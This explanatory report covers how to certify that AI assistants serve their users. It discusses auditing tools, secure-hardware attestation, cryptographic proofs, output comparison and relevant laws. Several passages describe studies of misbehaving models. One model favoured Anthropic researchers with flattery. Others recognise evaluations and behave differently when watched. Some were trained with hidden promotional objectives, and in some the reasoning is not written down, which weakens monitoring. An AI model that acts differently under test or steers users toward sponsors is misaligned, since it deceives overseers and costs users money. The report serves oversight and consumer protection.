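One behaviour resembles a loyalty problem that depends on who is asking. The model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. Chatting with the model rarely exposed this, and none of the internal tools helped. When the agent had the model write the user's side of conversations, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. From this clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model. The same technique might reveal that a savings assistant treats people with an inheritance differently.

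The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of investigations of the easiest group of models and 22.2% of the hardest. A certifier would not know which group a real assistant resembled. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually from ordinary training. But a stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 would probably do better, and none of the tools gave the agent the training data.

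Certification could not allow ten guesses, because a certifier must also avoid accusing a loyal assistant. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested an AI auditor on an ordinary Llama model with no planted behaviour. After reading 50 answers to direct questions about hidden goals, the auditor correctly concluded in only 8% of trials that the model had none. It usually described an imaginary goal of maximising user engagement. With two other sets of questions, it was right about half the time.

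Suppose 10 of 100 savings apps have a hidden sponsor, and an auditor catches 60% of them but also accuses half of the loyal apps. The auditor would accuse 6 disloyal apps and 45 loyal ones, so only about 12% of the accusations would be correct. Suspicions that an app was trained to increase engagement are a particular problem, because a company that earns money from advertising might really have trained it that way. The certifier would need to confirm the suspicion with a paired test or a training record before accusing anyone.

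### When the model suspects a test

A certificate is reliable only if the assistant treats users as it treated the certifier, which is less safe to assume if the model can tell the two apart. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help with overseeing AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one of its pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

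A model may consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is, or acting on the possibility. But if it does act on it, the certifier could greatly underestimate how often it steers users. Suppose a savings assistant steers 10% of users when it does not suspect a test and none when it does. If it suspected a test in 96% of the certifier's conversations and 1% of real ones, the certifier would measure a steering rate of 0.4%, while the rate for real users would be 9.9%.

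There is evidence that models suspect a test more often during tests than in real use. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements of internal activity that found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations with Claude. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time, and the weakest models would do so about 76% of the time. The newest model in each company's line did best.

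The evidence that suspicion of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers strengthened or weakened models' internal signs of test recognition. This changed the models' safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study, in which models behaved much the same whether or not their output stated that they were being tested.

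Developers could measure how test awareness affects a model's behaviour and publish the results. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its automated audit conversations with Mythos 5.2, internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

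Loyalty tests should be harder for a model to recognise than many safety tests. Asking where to keep $20,000 looks like an ordinary question, while a simulated chance to sabotage a company may not. The certifier can also take its questions from real conversations. A model that favours Bank B only because its deployer told it to has no obvious reason to hide this from a certifier, unless its training or prompt gives it one.

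The deployer has a much clearer reason than the model to behave differently during a test. It could recognise the certifier's accounts and serve them a different prompt, which would work even if the model did not suspect it was being tested. The certifier should therefore test through ordinary accounts that the deployer cannot link to it.

A certifier with access to the weights can also suppress the signs that a model recognises a test. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes a model that researchers had trained to behave differently in tests. When they adjusted its internal activity, it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Without the weights, the certifier may have to limit what it claims. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes that audits end in a restricted claim instead of a score. For example, a certificate could cover only the kinds of conversation in which the assistant showed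 no sign of recognising a test. An evaluator can also refuse to make a claim, as one did when the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

Reading the model's written reasoning is becoming a less complete check. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model it had tested before. Weighing a $100 commission against a small difference in interest rates is far simpler, so if the reasoning doesn't mention the commission, that is only weak evidence that the commission didn't affect the model's answer.

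### Whether commercial steering is easier to find

The auditors in these experiments had nobody to question and usually no documents. A deployer that takes commissions has contracts, invoices and sales forecasts, and it may have a system prompt that mentions the sponsor. Bank B has its own copy of the contract and its own record of the payments, so a certifier could ask the bank to confirm them, much as accountants ask banks to confirm a client's balance. At Schwab and Practice Fusion, the strongest evidence came from internal records.

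A company that steers users for money also has to do it fairly often. At $100 per account, the deployer needs 10,000 extra accounts to earn $1 million a year. If one in ten users follows the advice, the app has to change its recommendation for 100,000 people. In an app with 10 million savings conversations a year, that is 1% of conversations, which a paired test of about 78,000 runs could detect. A hidden goal other than making money might matter even if it affected a single conversation. The argument is also weaker for the largest assistants, which could earn $1 million by steering too rarely to measure, although that sum would hardly be worth the risk to them.

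Inspecting the model can also help reveal a conflict of interest. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes models that researchers trained to pursue planted objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. The researchers found components of internal activity that were 5 to 22 times as strong on average when the models pursued these objectives as in ordinary answers. Suppressing the components stopped the promotion. But the researchers already knew the objectives and found the components using conversations that displayed them. A certifier could use the same method to check whether a model favors a known sponsor, but would have more trouble if the sponsor were unknown.

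Contracts and payments won't reveal all commercial steering. The gain may stay within the corporate group, as at Schwab, or the preference may come from training on sales figures or from web pages that outsiders wrote to influence the assistant. A deployer can also withhold a contract or describe a commission as a marketing fee. Commercial steering is therefore probably easier to find than a secret goal if the certifier can demand records and confirm them with other companies, but this advantage is much smaller if the certifier sees only the answers.

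### What can change after certification

Once the certifier has finished, each part of the system can change separately:

- The developer can replace the weights, or serve a compressed version that costs less to run.
- The deployer can edit the system prompt in minutes, or switch off the reasoning setting.
- The operator of an outside tool can change what it returns, without telling the deployer.
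- The advertising layer can gain a new sponsor or begin passing information to the model that writes the answer.

Under the 2011 pension rule, relevant changes to a model required a new certificate, but the adviser was responsible for recognising them. Users of AI services have reason to want better proof. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study of 31 commercial services running open-weight Llama models, 11 of which gave outputs statistically incompatible with the published weights. Those services may only have been saving money, but a user could not have seen the difference in an ordinary answer.

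### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run software in a protected area that the server's owner cannot alter unnoticed. They can then produce an attestation, or technical proof of which model and settings produced an answer:

1. The certifier computes a hash of the software and weights it examined. A hash is a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the original.
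2. When the deployer starts the system, the processor computes a hash of what it loads.
3. The processor signs this hash with a secret key that its manufacturer built in.
4. The user's software checks the signature and compares the two hashes.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers secure hardware the most robust protection against a company that swaps models in software, but notes that companies have to support it. The method needs particular processors, and Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that it does not extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips. Users also have to trust the chip maker's keys and software, and trust that nobody can extract secrets by observing the chip's physical behaviour.

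An attestation covers only what the processor includes in the hash. If the deployer sends the system prompt along with each question, the hash of the weights and software will be the same whatever the prompt contains. To support a loyalty certificate, the attestation would have to cover the prompt and the software that calls outside tools and inserts advertisements.

### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof can show that a company performed a particular calculation without revealing the company's secrets or requiring the user to trust a chip maker. The company first publishes a commitment, a string that fixes the model's weights and settings without disclosing them. For each answer, it then produces a proof that the committed model generated that answer. An ordinary computer can check the proof.

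Proving every layer of a model is slow. Song describes an earlier system, FlashProve, as the most efficient of those that do this, but it takes roughly 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as a fast server needs to process the prompt. Its proofs also cover a simplified version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, which can give different answers from the version that users get.

Song's own system works with the version that is actually running and checks only a random sample of the calculation. By default, it takes 105 samples from each of three groups of steps. If half the steps in a group are wrong, the chance that all 105 samples miss them is:

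$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{105} = 2^{-105}$$

A dishonest company could discard failed proofs and try again. Even after 2<sup>64</sup> attempts, its chance of success would be about 2<sup>−41</sup>, or 1 in 2 trillion.

The most complete test used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind the leading assistants. The test used fewer samples and a weaker guarantee, and one proof took about 450 seconds on a graphics processor. If renting the processor costs $2 an hour, that is about 25 cents per answer. A certifier could afford about $250 to check a random selection of 1,000 answers, but a deployer could hardly afford to prove every answer. Song also ran the system on a model with 4 billion parameters in a reduced development setting. For a model with 30 billion, Song proved one part of the calculation in 1.5 seconds, with the sampled pieces of the weights public.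 Song has not yet proved that the proofs from the fastest version reveal nothing secret.

The default settings would suit a user who worries about getting a cheaper model, but not one who worries about steering, because they guarantee detection only when at least half of the calculation or half of the tokens are wrong. Steering may require changing only the name of a bank, and a three-token name is 1% of a 300-token answer. The 105 samples would miss that change about 35% of the time, so a company that can retry would need about three attempts on average to succeed. Song excludes such small changes from the guarantee. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% would take 2,073 samples instead of 315, about 6.6 times as many, and the bank's name would still fall below the threshold.

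The proof also doesn't show that an outside tool returned accurate information. It doesn't cover text from a second model, such as one that writes advertisements, unless the company makes a separate commitment to that model.

### Comparing outputs

The cheapest method doesn't require the deployer's help. A tester repeatedly asks the running system and a trusted copy of the certified model the same questions, then compares how often each answer appears. A difference too large to be due to chance means that something has changed.

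*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses this approach to detect when a service replaces a 9-billion-parameter Google model with a version compressed to 4 bits per weight. It covers models whose weights are public. For a private model, the developer would have to give the certifier a copy or keep the certified version available on a separate server.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that a substitute model is harder to detect when the deployer uses it for only some answers. Suppose the certified model names Bank B in 50% of answers and a substitute does so in 60%. By the formula for paired tests, a tester needs about 380 runs of each system to detect a complete replacement. If the deployer uses the substitute for only one answer in ten, the gap shrinks to one percentage point and the tester needs about 39,000 runs of each. The comparison is much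 more sensitive if the tester can see the probabilities the model assigns to each word, but the deployer has to provide them.

Comparing two systems' outputs cannot establish why they differ or prove that the systems are the same. A difference could come from a new sponsor or a harmless software update, and systems with different objectives can give the same answers to every question the tester asked.

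### A system prompt that changes overnight

Suppose a certifier approves the savings app on Monday, when its system prompt tells the model to recommend the best account for the user. On Tuesday, the deployer adds a sentence: "If two accounts pay within 0.1 percentage points of each other, recommend Bank B." Bank A pays 4.1% and Bank B pays 4.0%, so the app now recommends Bank B instead of Bank A, and a user who follows that advice with $20,000 earns $20 less over the year.

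| Check | Result on Tuesday |
|---|---|
| Attestation of the weights and software | Passes, because neither has changed |
| Attestation that also covers the prompt | Fails, because the hash is different |
| Cryptographic proof with a commitment to the prompt | The deployer cannot produce a valid proof under Monday's commitment |
| Output comparison on general savings questions | Probably passes, unless the test is very large |
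| Output comparison on accounts with similar rates | Probably fails after a few dozen runs |

Song's system detects this change without relying on the samples, because every proof checks the whole prompt against the commitment. The deployer could publish a new commitment that includes Tuesday's prompt, and proofs would then be valid again. The user is protected only if something compares the new commitment with the one on the certificate. Few people would make that comparison by hand, and the deployer controls the app, so the certifier would have to supply the checking software itself or persuade the makers of phones and browsers to build it in.

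Suppose accounts with nearly equal rates come up in 5% of the test questions, and the new sentence raises Bank B's share of those answers from 50% to 90%. Its share of all answers then rises from 50% to 52%, and a tester comparing outputs would need about 9,800 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A tester who asks only about accounts with nearly equal rates would need about 17 runs of each.

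Signed records are a simpler aid. *AEX* (2026) proposes that AI services sign a record that ties each request to its response and distinguishes unauthorised changes to the request from rewriting that the user has accepted. Song objects that such a record comes from the party that users suspect. In the savings app, however, the deployer writes the prompt and the developer runs the model. If the developer signed a hash of every prompt it received, the deployer could not later deny Tuesday's change. This would not help where one company is both developer and deployer.

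The deployer also has good reasons to change the prompt, such as adding the date or the latest interest rates. If every such change voided the certificate, the certificate would rarely last a day. The certifier could approve a fixed text with blank fields and restrict each field to a date, a number or the name of an account. Without that restriction, the deployer could leave the approved text unchanged and write "featured partner: Bank B" in a field meant for interest rates. DALBAR similarly warned that advisers could bias a sound model through its settings.

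## Laws and proposals that could support a loyalty certificate

A certifier without legal backing can only ask for contracts, prompts and training records. A law could give it the right to see them and could punish companies that lie about them. How well a law or proposal would support a certificate depends on whether it covers conflicts of interest with the user, who chooses and pays the assessor, what the assessor can see, and what happens if the certificate is false.

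### Audits of the leading developers

Illinois is the only US state that requires independent audits of the leading AI developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires a "large frontier developer" to hire a third party to audit it every year from 2028. The term covers companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The law does not apply to the owner of the savings app, because the owner rents a model instead of training one.

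The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which covers only basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses, and catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Theft by false pretences is one of the listed crimes, so the section could cover commercial steering that amounted to theft. But at $40 a user, the savings app would have to cheat more than 25 million people in one incident.

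The Act's strongest feature as a model for a loyalty law is the access it gives auditors. An auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, although the developer can require the auditor to read documents on site or take no notes. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. According to DLA Piper (2026), no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report.

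A developer that skips the audit or makes false statements about catastrophic risk faces a fine of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report, and it gives users no right to sue. Another weakness, also present in PwC's assessments of Facebook, is that the company being assessed writes much of the standard. The Act lists ten topics that the developer's safety framework must address, but the developer sets the risk thresholds.

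Critics doubted that anyone was qualified to do the audits. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* quotes the state Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, as saying that nothing in an earlier draft would stop his next-door neighbour from becoming an auditor. Legislators then required auditors to have "demonstrated competence", but not a licence. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) still object in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law describes a profession that does not exist.

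California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's law as generally similar. Unlike the other two, Illinois also requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would also provide for independent audits, DLA Piper reports. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a bill, apparently Californian, for independent child-safety audits of chatbots. None of these audits would establish whether an assistant favours a sponsor.

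### European law

The EU's AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive AI techniques, but only if they distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Losing $40 on a savings account is unlikely to qualify. Goodwin (2025) notes that chatbots otherwise face minimal obligations under the Act. The Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems cover software that assesses creditworthiness, for example, but not software that recommends a bank. Providers of high-risk systems mostly assess those systems themselves.

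The most powerful general-purpose models must meet further requirements. A voluntary code of practice for their developers lists harmful manipulation of large populations as one of four main risks. The code might therefore cover an assistant that steered millions of users, although it focuses more on dangers from a model's capabilities than on the contracts of the company that runs it.

The EU's consumer rules on unfair commercial practices already require companies to disclose clearly when someone has paid for a higher ranking in search results. An assistant's list of savings accounts looks much like search results, but it is less clear whether the rule covers advice in a conversation. The rule also requires only disclosure, so a company may sell the top position if it tells users.

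On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed to replace these rules with a Digital Fairness Act. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal keeps the substance of the old rules and adds nearly twenty obligations on matters such as manipulative design. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect consumers well when AI agents are involved.

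### American bills on advertising in chatbots

*2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) covers 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, and most of the provisions it tracks deal with matters such as age checks, self-harm and emotional dependence. Utah's HB 452, which is already in force, limits advertising in conversations with mental health chatbots. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* lists SB 624, a 2025 North Carolina bill, under "Duty of Loyalty". A federal bill from Senator Edward Markey would ban chatbot advertisements to minors, according to his office.

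Two bills in the US House of Representatives would do much more about conflicts of interest with adult users. Representative Seth Magaziner introduced the *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026) in August. It would require companies that run an assistant with more than 50,000 monthly users to disclose when a payment influences an answer, including when it causes the assistant to leave a brand out. They would also have to disclose when a sponsor provided or funded the system prompt, the training data or a source that the assistant searched.

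Companies would have to keep an up-to-date internal register of every commercial arrangement that influences answers, and let users ask whether one applied to their conversation. The reply should come from the register, not the model, since OpenAI has had to correct what ChatGPT said about its own advertisements. Users could sue for their losses or up to $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and courts could award triple that amount if the violation was deliberate. If Bank B paid a $100 commission for each account, one successful $1,000 claim would offset ten commissions.

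The bill has two gaps. It defines a commercial arrangement as an exchange that "influences the content" of an answer, so the savings app's owner could leave Bank B out of the register by claiming that the commission has no influence. The bill doesn't require anyone to run the paired test that could prove otherwise. It partly closes this gap by requiring disclosure of every affiliate link or referral code, whether or not it influenced the answer. The definition also seems to miss a company that favours its own products, as Schwab did with its bank, because the company exchanges no money with an outsider.

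Disclosure may not help users much either, since labels did not significantly reduce persuasion in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues. The register would be the bill's most useful feature for a certifier. The bill gives outside assessors no right to see the register, but a certifier could refuse to certify a company that withheld it. A company would also take a greater risk by falsifying a legally required record than by giving a certifier a misleading answer.

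The *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), from Representative Valerie Foushee, would go beyond disclosure by prohibiting a provider from using a conversation to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it. The bill defines an advertisement broadly enough to include a promotional sentence that a bank paid for, so it would apparently prohibit the savings app from recommending Bank B for a commission in reply to a user's question. It would also prohibit OpenAI from matching advertisements to the topic of a conversation. But the bill exempts software that can respond only within a narrow purpose, so it might not apply to an app that discussed only savings.

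| Law or bill | Does it cover conflicts with the user? | Who picks and pays the assessor? | What can the assessor see? | What follows from a false statement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | No | The developer | Everything reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | Fines for the developer, but none set for the auditor |
| California and New York laws | No | No assessor required | Not applicable | Fines for the developer |
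| EU AI Act | Only manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Usually the provider itself, or an outside body that it picks and pays | An outside body can see documentation and, if necessary, training data and the model | Fines for misleading the authorities or the outside body |
| EU consumer rules, current and proposed | Mainly undisclosed payments | Public authorities investigate | Whatever their legal powers allow | Penalties for the company |
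| AI Advertising Disclosure Act | Yes, if an outsider pays | No assessor required | Not applicable | Action by regulators and claims by users |
| People-First Chatbot Act | Yes, if the conversation determines the advertisement | The provider assesses itself, for other kinds of harm | Its own records | Action by regulators and claims of up to $10,000 per violation |

### Loyalty to users and to shareholders

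None of these laws or bills would impose a general duty to put the user first. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed a limited version of one in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). Online companies, like doctors and lawyers, know a great deal about people who have little choice but to trust them, so Balkin thought the law should stop the companies from using this information against those people. The duty would be narrower than a doctor's and would still let companies earn money from ads.

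Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders, so if the company earns its money by exploiting users' attention and data, they cannot serve both shareholders and users. Khan and Pozen also worried that calling such companies fiduciaries would make stronger reforms seem unnecessary.

As a claim about law, the objection would also rule out the fiduciary duty that many investment advisers owe their clients while belonging to companies with shareholders. Shareholders are entitled only to profits that the company can lawfully earn, so a legal duty to users limits what directors may do for shareholders. Balkin gave much the same answer.

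The objection is stronger as a claim about incentives. Schwab's automated adviser owed its clients loyalty, and Schwab still set their cash holdings to suit its own revenue. The problem is worse for a company that would lose most of its revenue by being loyal. If the savings app's only revenue is commissions from Bank B, a strict duty would force it to find another business model, and a lenient one would leave the conflict in place. Balkin's proposed duty allows advertising, so users might expect a certificate based on it to guarantee more than it does.

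In *AI Loyalty* (2020), Anthony Aguirre and colleagues consider an AI system loyal to the extent that it minimises conflicts of interest, makes them transparent and prioritises its users' interests. They hope that loyal products will attract customers, which would bring the interests of users and shareholders closer together. This is plausible only if customers can recognise loyalty, which a credible certificate could help them do. The certifier would still have to decide how much loyalty to require, and how much credit to give for disclosing a conflict instead of removing it.

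### Separating the teams

Lange applies fiduciary duties specifically to AI assistants that people use over a long period. A company takes on these duties when it designs an assistant to appear to act for the user and invites the user to rely on it, whatever the terms of service say. Someone who has shared months of spending records with the savings app would have a strong claim to loyalty, while someone who asks a search engine a single question might have none. If different companies develop and deploy the assistant, each owes the duties that match what it controls.

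To protect design decisions from commercial pressure, Lange proposes four measures:

1. The teams responsible for engagement figures are separate from those that design training, testing and other features that affect users.
2. Independent reviewers check training and testing against the user's interests.
3. The company keeps records of the reasons for its decisions.
4. Identifiable people are accountable for those decisions.

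At the savings app, staff whose bonuses depended on new accounts could not edit the system prompt or choose the training examples. A certifier could check this from job descriptions, bonus targets and the log of who changed the prompt, without running the model. This evidence would be useful for judging advice that has no agreed right answer, such as retirement planning.

Separate teams still work for the same company, and a chief executive who wants more accounts can overrule the designers. If training rewards engagement, separating the teams won't change what the model learns. Lange acknowledges that the measures only neutralise the conflict and depend on engineers finding a way to separate engagement from what training optimises. Lange warns that companies may adopt weak versions of the measures and claim to have done their duty.

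Lange wants decisions about monitoring harm to users to be reviewed by people who have no commercial relationship with the company, can see its training data and cost models, and are free to publish what they find. The same conditions would suit a loyalty review. But the first condition rules out reviewers paid by the company, so someone else would have to fund the review, and Lange does not say who.

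### Who could do the assessing

In work from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. Auditors at the lowest level examine particular systems for a limited time, while those at the highest continuously verify the company's claims and can rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a starting point for the field and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

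The levels apply to claims about safety and security, but a loyalty certificate could use the same idea. Users would learn more from "Level 1, tested through the public app" than from "certified loyal". The label would still need a plain explanation, because most users would not know that a higher level means better evidence, not a more loyal assistant.

Under a second proposal, governments would license private bodies, often called independent verification organisations, to check whether AI companies meet public goals. As first drafted, SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have given certified developers some protection from injury lawsuits. Such protection would give companies a reason to seek certification, but it could weaken an injured user's claim if the certificate was mistaken.

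Licensing would make a false pass riskier for the certifier. In the earlier example, a false pass earned the certifier $200,000 at an expected cost of $150,000. If exposure also cost it a licence worth $5 million, the expected cost would double to $300,000 and the false pass would lose money. This deterrent depends on the government's willingness to withdraw licences, and companies could still choose the most lenient licensed certifier.

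Consumer organisations could test assistants without anyone's permission. Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that buys the products it reviews and carries no outside advertising, could open ordinary accounts with the savings app, and the deployer would struggle to tell that they belonged to a tester. It could catch plain mistakes, such as the app recommending Bank B when Bank A is better in every respect. But it could not read the system prompt or see what the app would have recommended without the commission. Consumer Reports also earns commissions from some of the shopping links on its website, so it would have to disclose its own interests if it assessed shopping assistants.

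| Proposal | Does it cover conflicts with the user? | Who picks and pays the assessor? | What can the assessor see? | What follows from a false certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lange's independent review | Yes | Unspecified, but reviewers may have no commercial tie | Training data, monitoring systems and cost models | No legal penalty specified |
| AVERI's assurance levels | Not specifically | Usually the company | More at each level | Depends on the contract and local law |
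| Licensed verification organisations | Only if the licence requires it | The company, from a licensed list | Whatever the licence requires | The organisation could lose its licence |
| Consumer organisations | Yes | The organisation itself | What an ordinary user sees | Damage to its reputation |

### Capture, cost, false comfort and trade secrets

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law, as Malackowski and Malackowski note. Their support does not prove that the law is weak, but an assessor that depends on a few large companies may gradually adopt their view of what is reasonable. Assigning assessors at random and paying them from a central pool of fees reduced a similar problem in Gujarat, and neither measure requires a government assessor. A licensing body would need the same protection, because companies could lobby it for easier standards.

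The burden of an audit depends mostly on the size of the company. A certificate that cost $200,000 a year would take 0.02% of OpenAI's advertising revenue, which had reached an annual rate of $1 billion in August 2026. A savings app that earned $1 million in commissions would pay 20% of that income. Magaziner's threshold of 50,000 monthly users would exempt the smallest apps, but an app below it can still cost its users money. A fee based on commission income would be fairer, and small deployers could use a standard prompt that the certifier had already approved.

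False comfort is harder to deal with. A user who sees a badge may stop comparing banks, and would then be worse off if the certificate covered only contracts while the bias came from training. Certifiers could replace the general badge with a specific claim, such as "no bank pays this app", which would be more accurate, but people may still read it as a promise of good advice. Certifiers should test the wording on ordinary users before adopting it.

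Companies can reasonably object to showing their training methods to a consultant who works for a competitor. The Illinois law deals with this through on-site reading, confidentiality rules and redaction, and requires the developer to describe and justify what it removes. A loyalty certificate would require publishing few secrets. For example, the certifier can state that the commission differs between banks without revealing the rates. But a company should not be able to redact the finding itself, which the Illinois law might allow if the finding contained a trade secret. The regulator should at least receive the full report.

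### Removing the incentive

Banning banks from paying the savings app would leave much less to certify. Britain banned commissions on most retail investment advice from the end of 2012, and a 2014 Europe Economics review for the regulator found that sales had fallen for products that had paid higher commissions. Fee levelling, which the US pension rules allow, would remove less of the incentive than a ban.

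The savings app would need another source of income. If 5% of its users open an account at Bank B each year, the $100 commission brings in an average of $5 per user, so a $5 annual subscription would replace it. That seems cheap for neutral advice on $20,000, but some people would not pay and would lose the service. Others might not believe that a free rival costs them anything.

*Monetizing Intelligence* presents a mathematical model of a monopoly AI company that chooses the quality, price and amount of advertising of each plan. Advertising makes answers less useful but can pay for service to people the company would not otherwise serve. Under some conditions, consumers as a group do best with a moderate cap on advertising. Without a cap, advertising degrades the cheaper plans too much, and the company can charge subscribers more because the alternatives are worse. A complete ban removes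 revenue that pays for better service.

The result assumes a monopoly. Competition could lower subscription prices and make a ban less costly, and the model does not determine how strict the best cap would be in practice. A cap would also reduce the need for certification much less than a ban would. An assistant that shows half as many advertisements still has an incentive to favor advertisers, and a tester would find the smaller influence harder to detect.

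A service without advertising can still have other conflicts. Its developer might recommend its own products, keep users talking so that they renew their subscriptions, or train the model on web pages that companies wrote to promote themselves. A ban on outside payments would not have stopped Schwab from moving clients' cash to its own bank. But an accountant can check a claim that the assistant's developer and deployer receive no payment from anyone the assistant might recommend, without deciding which bank was best for the user.
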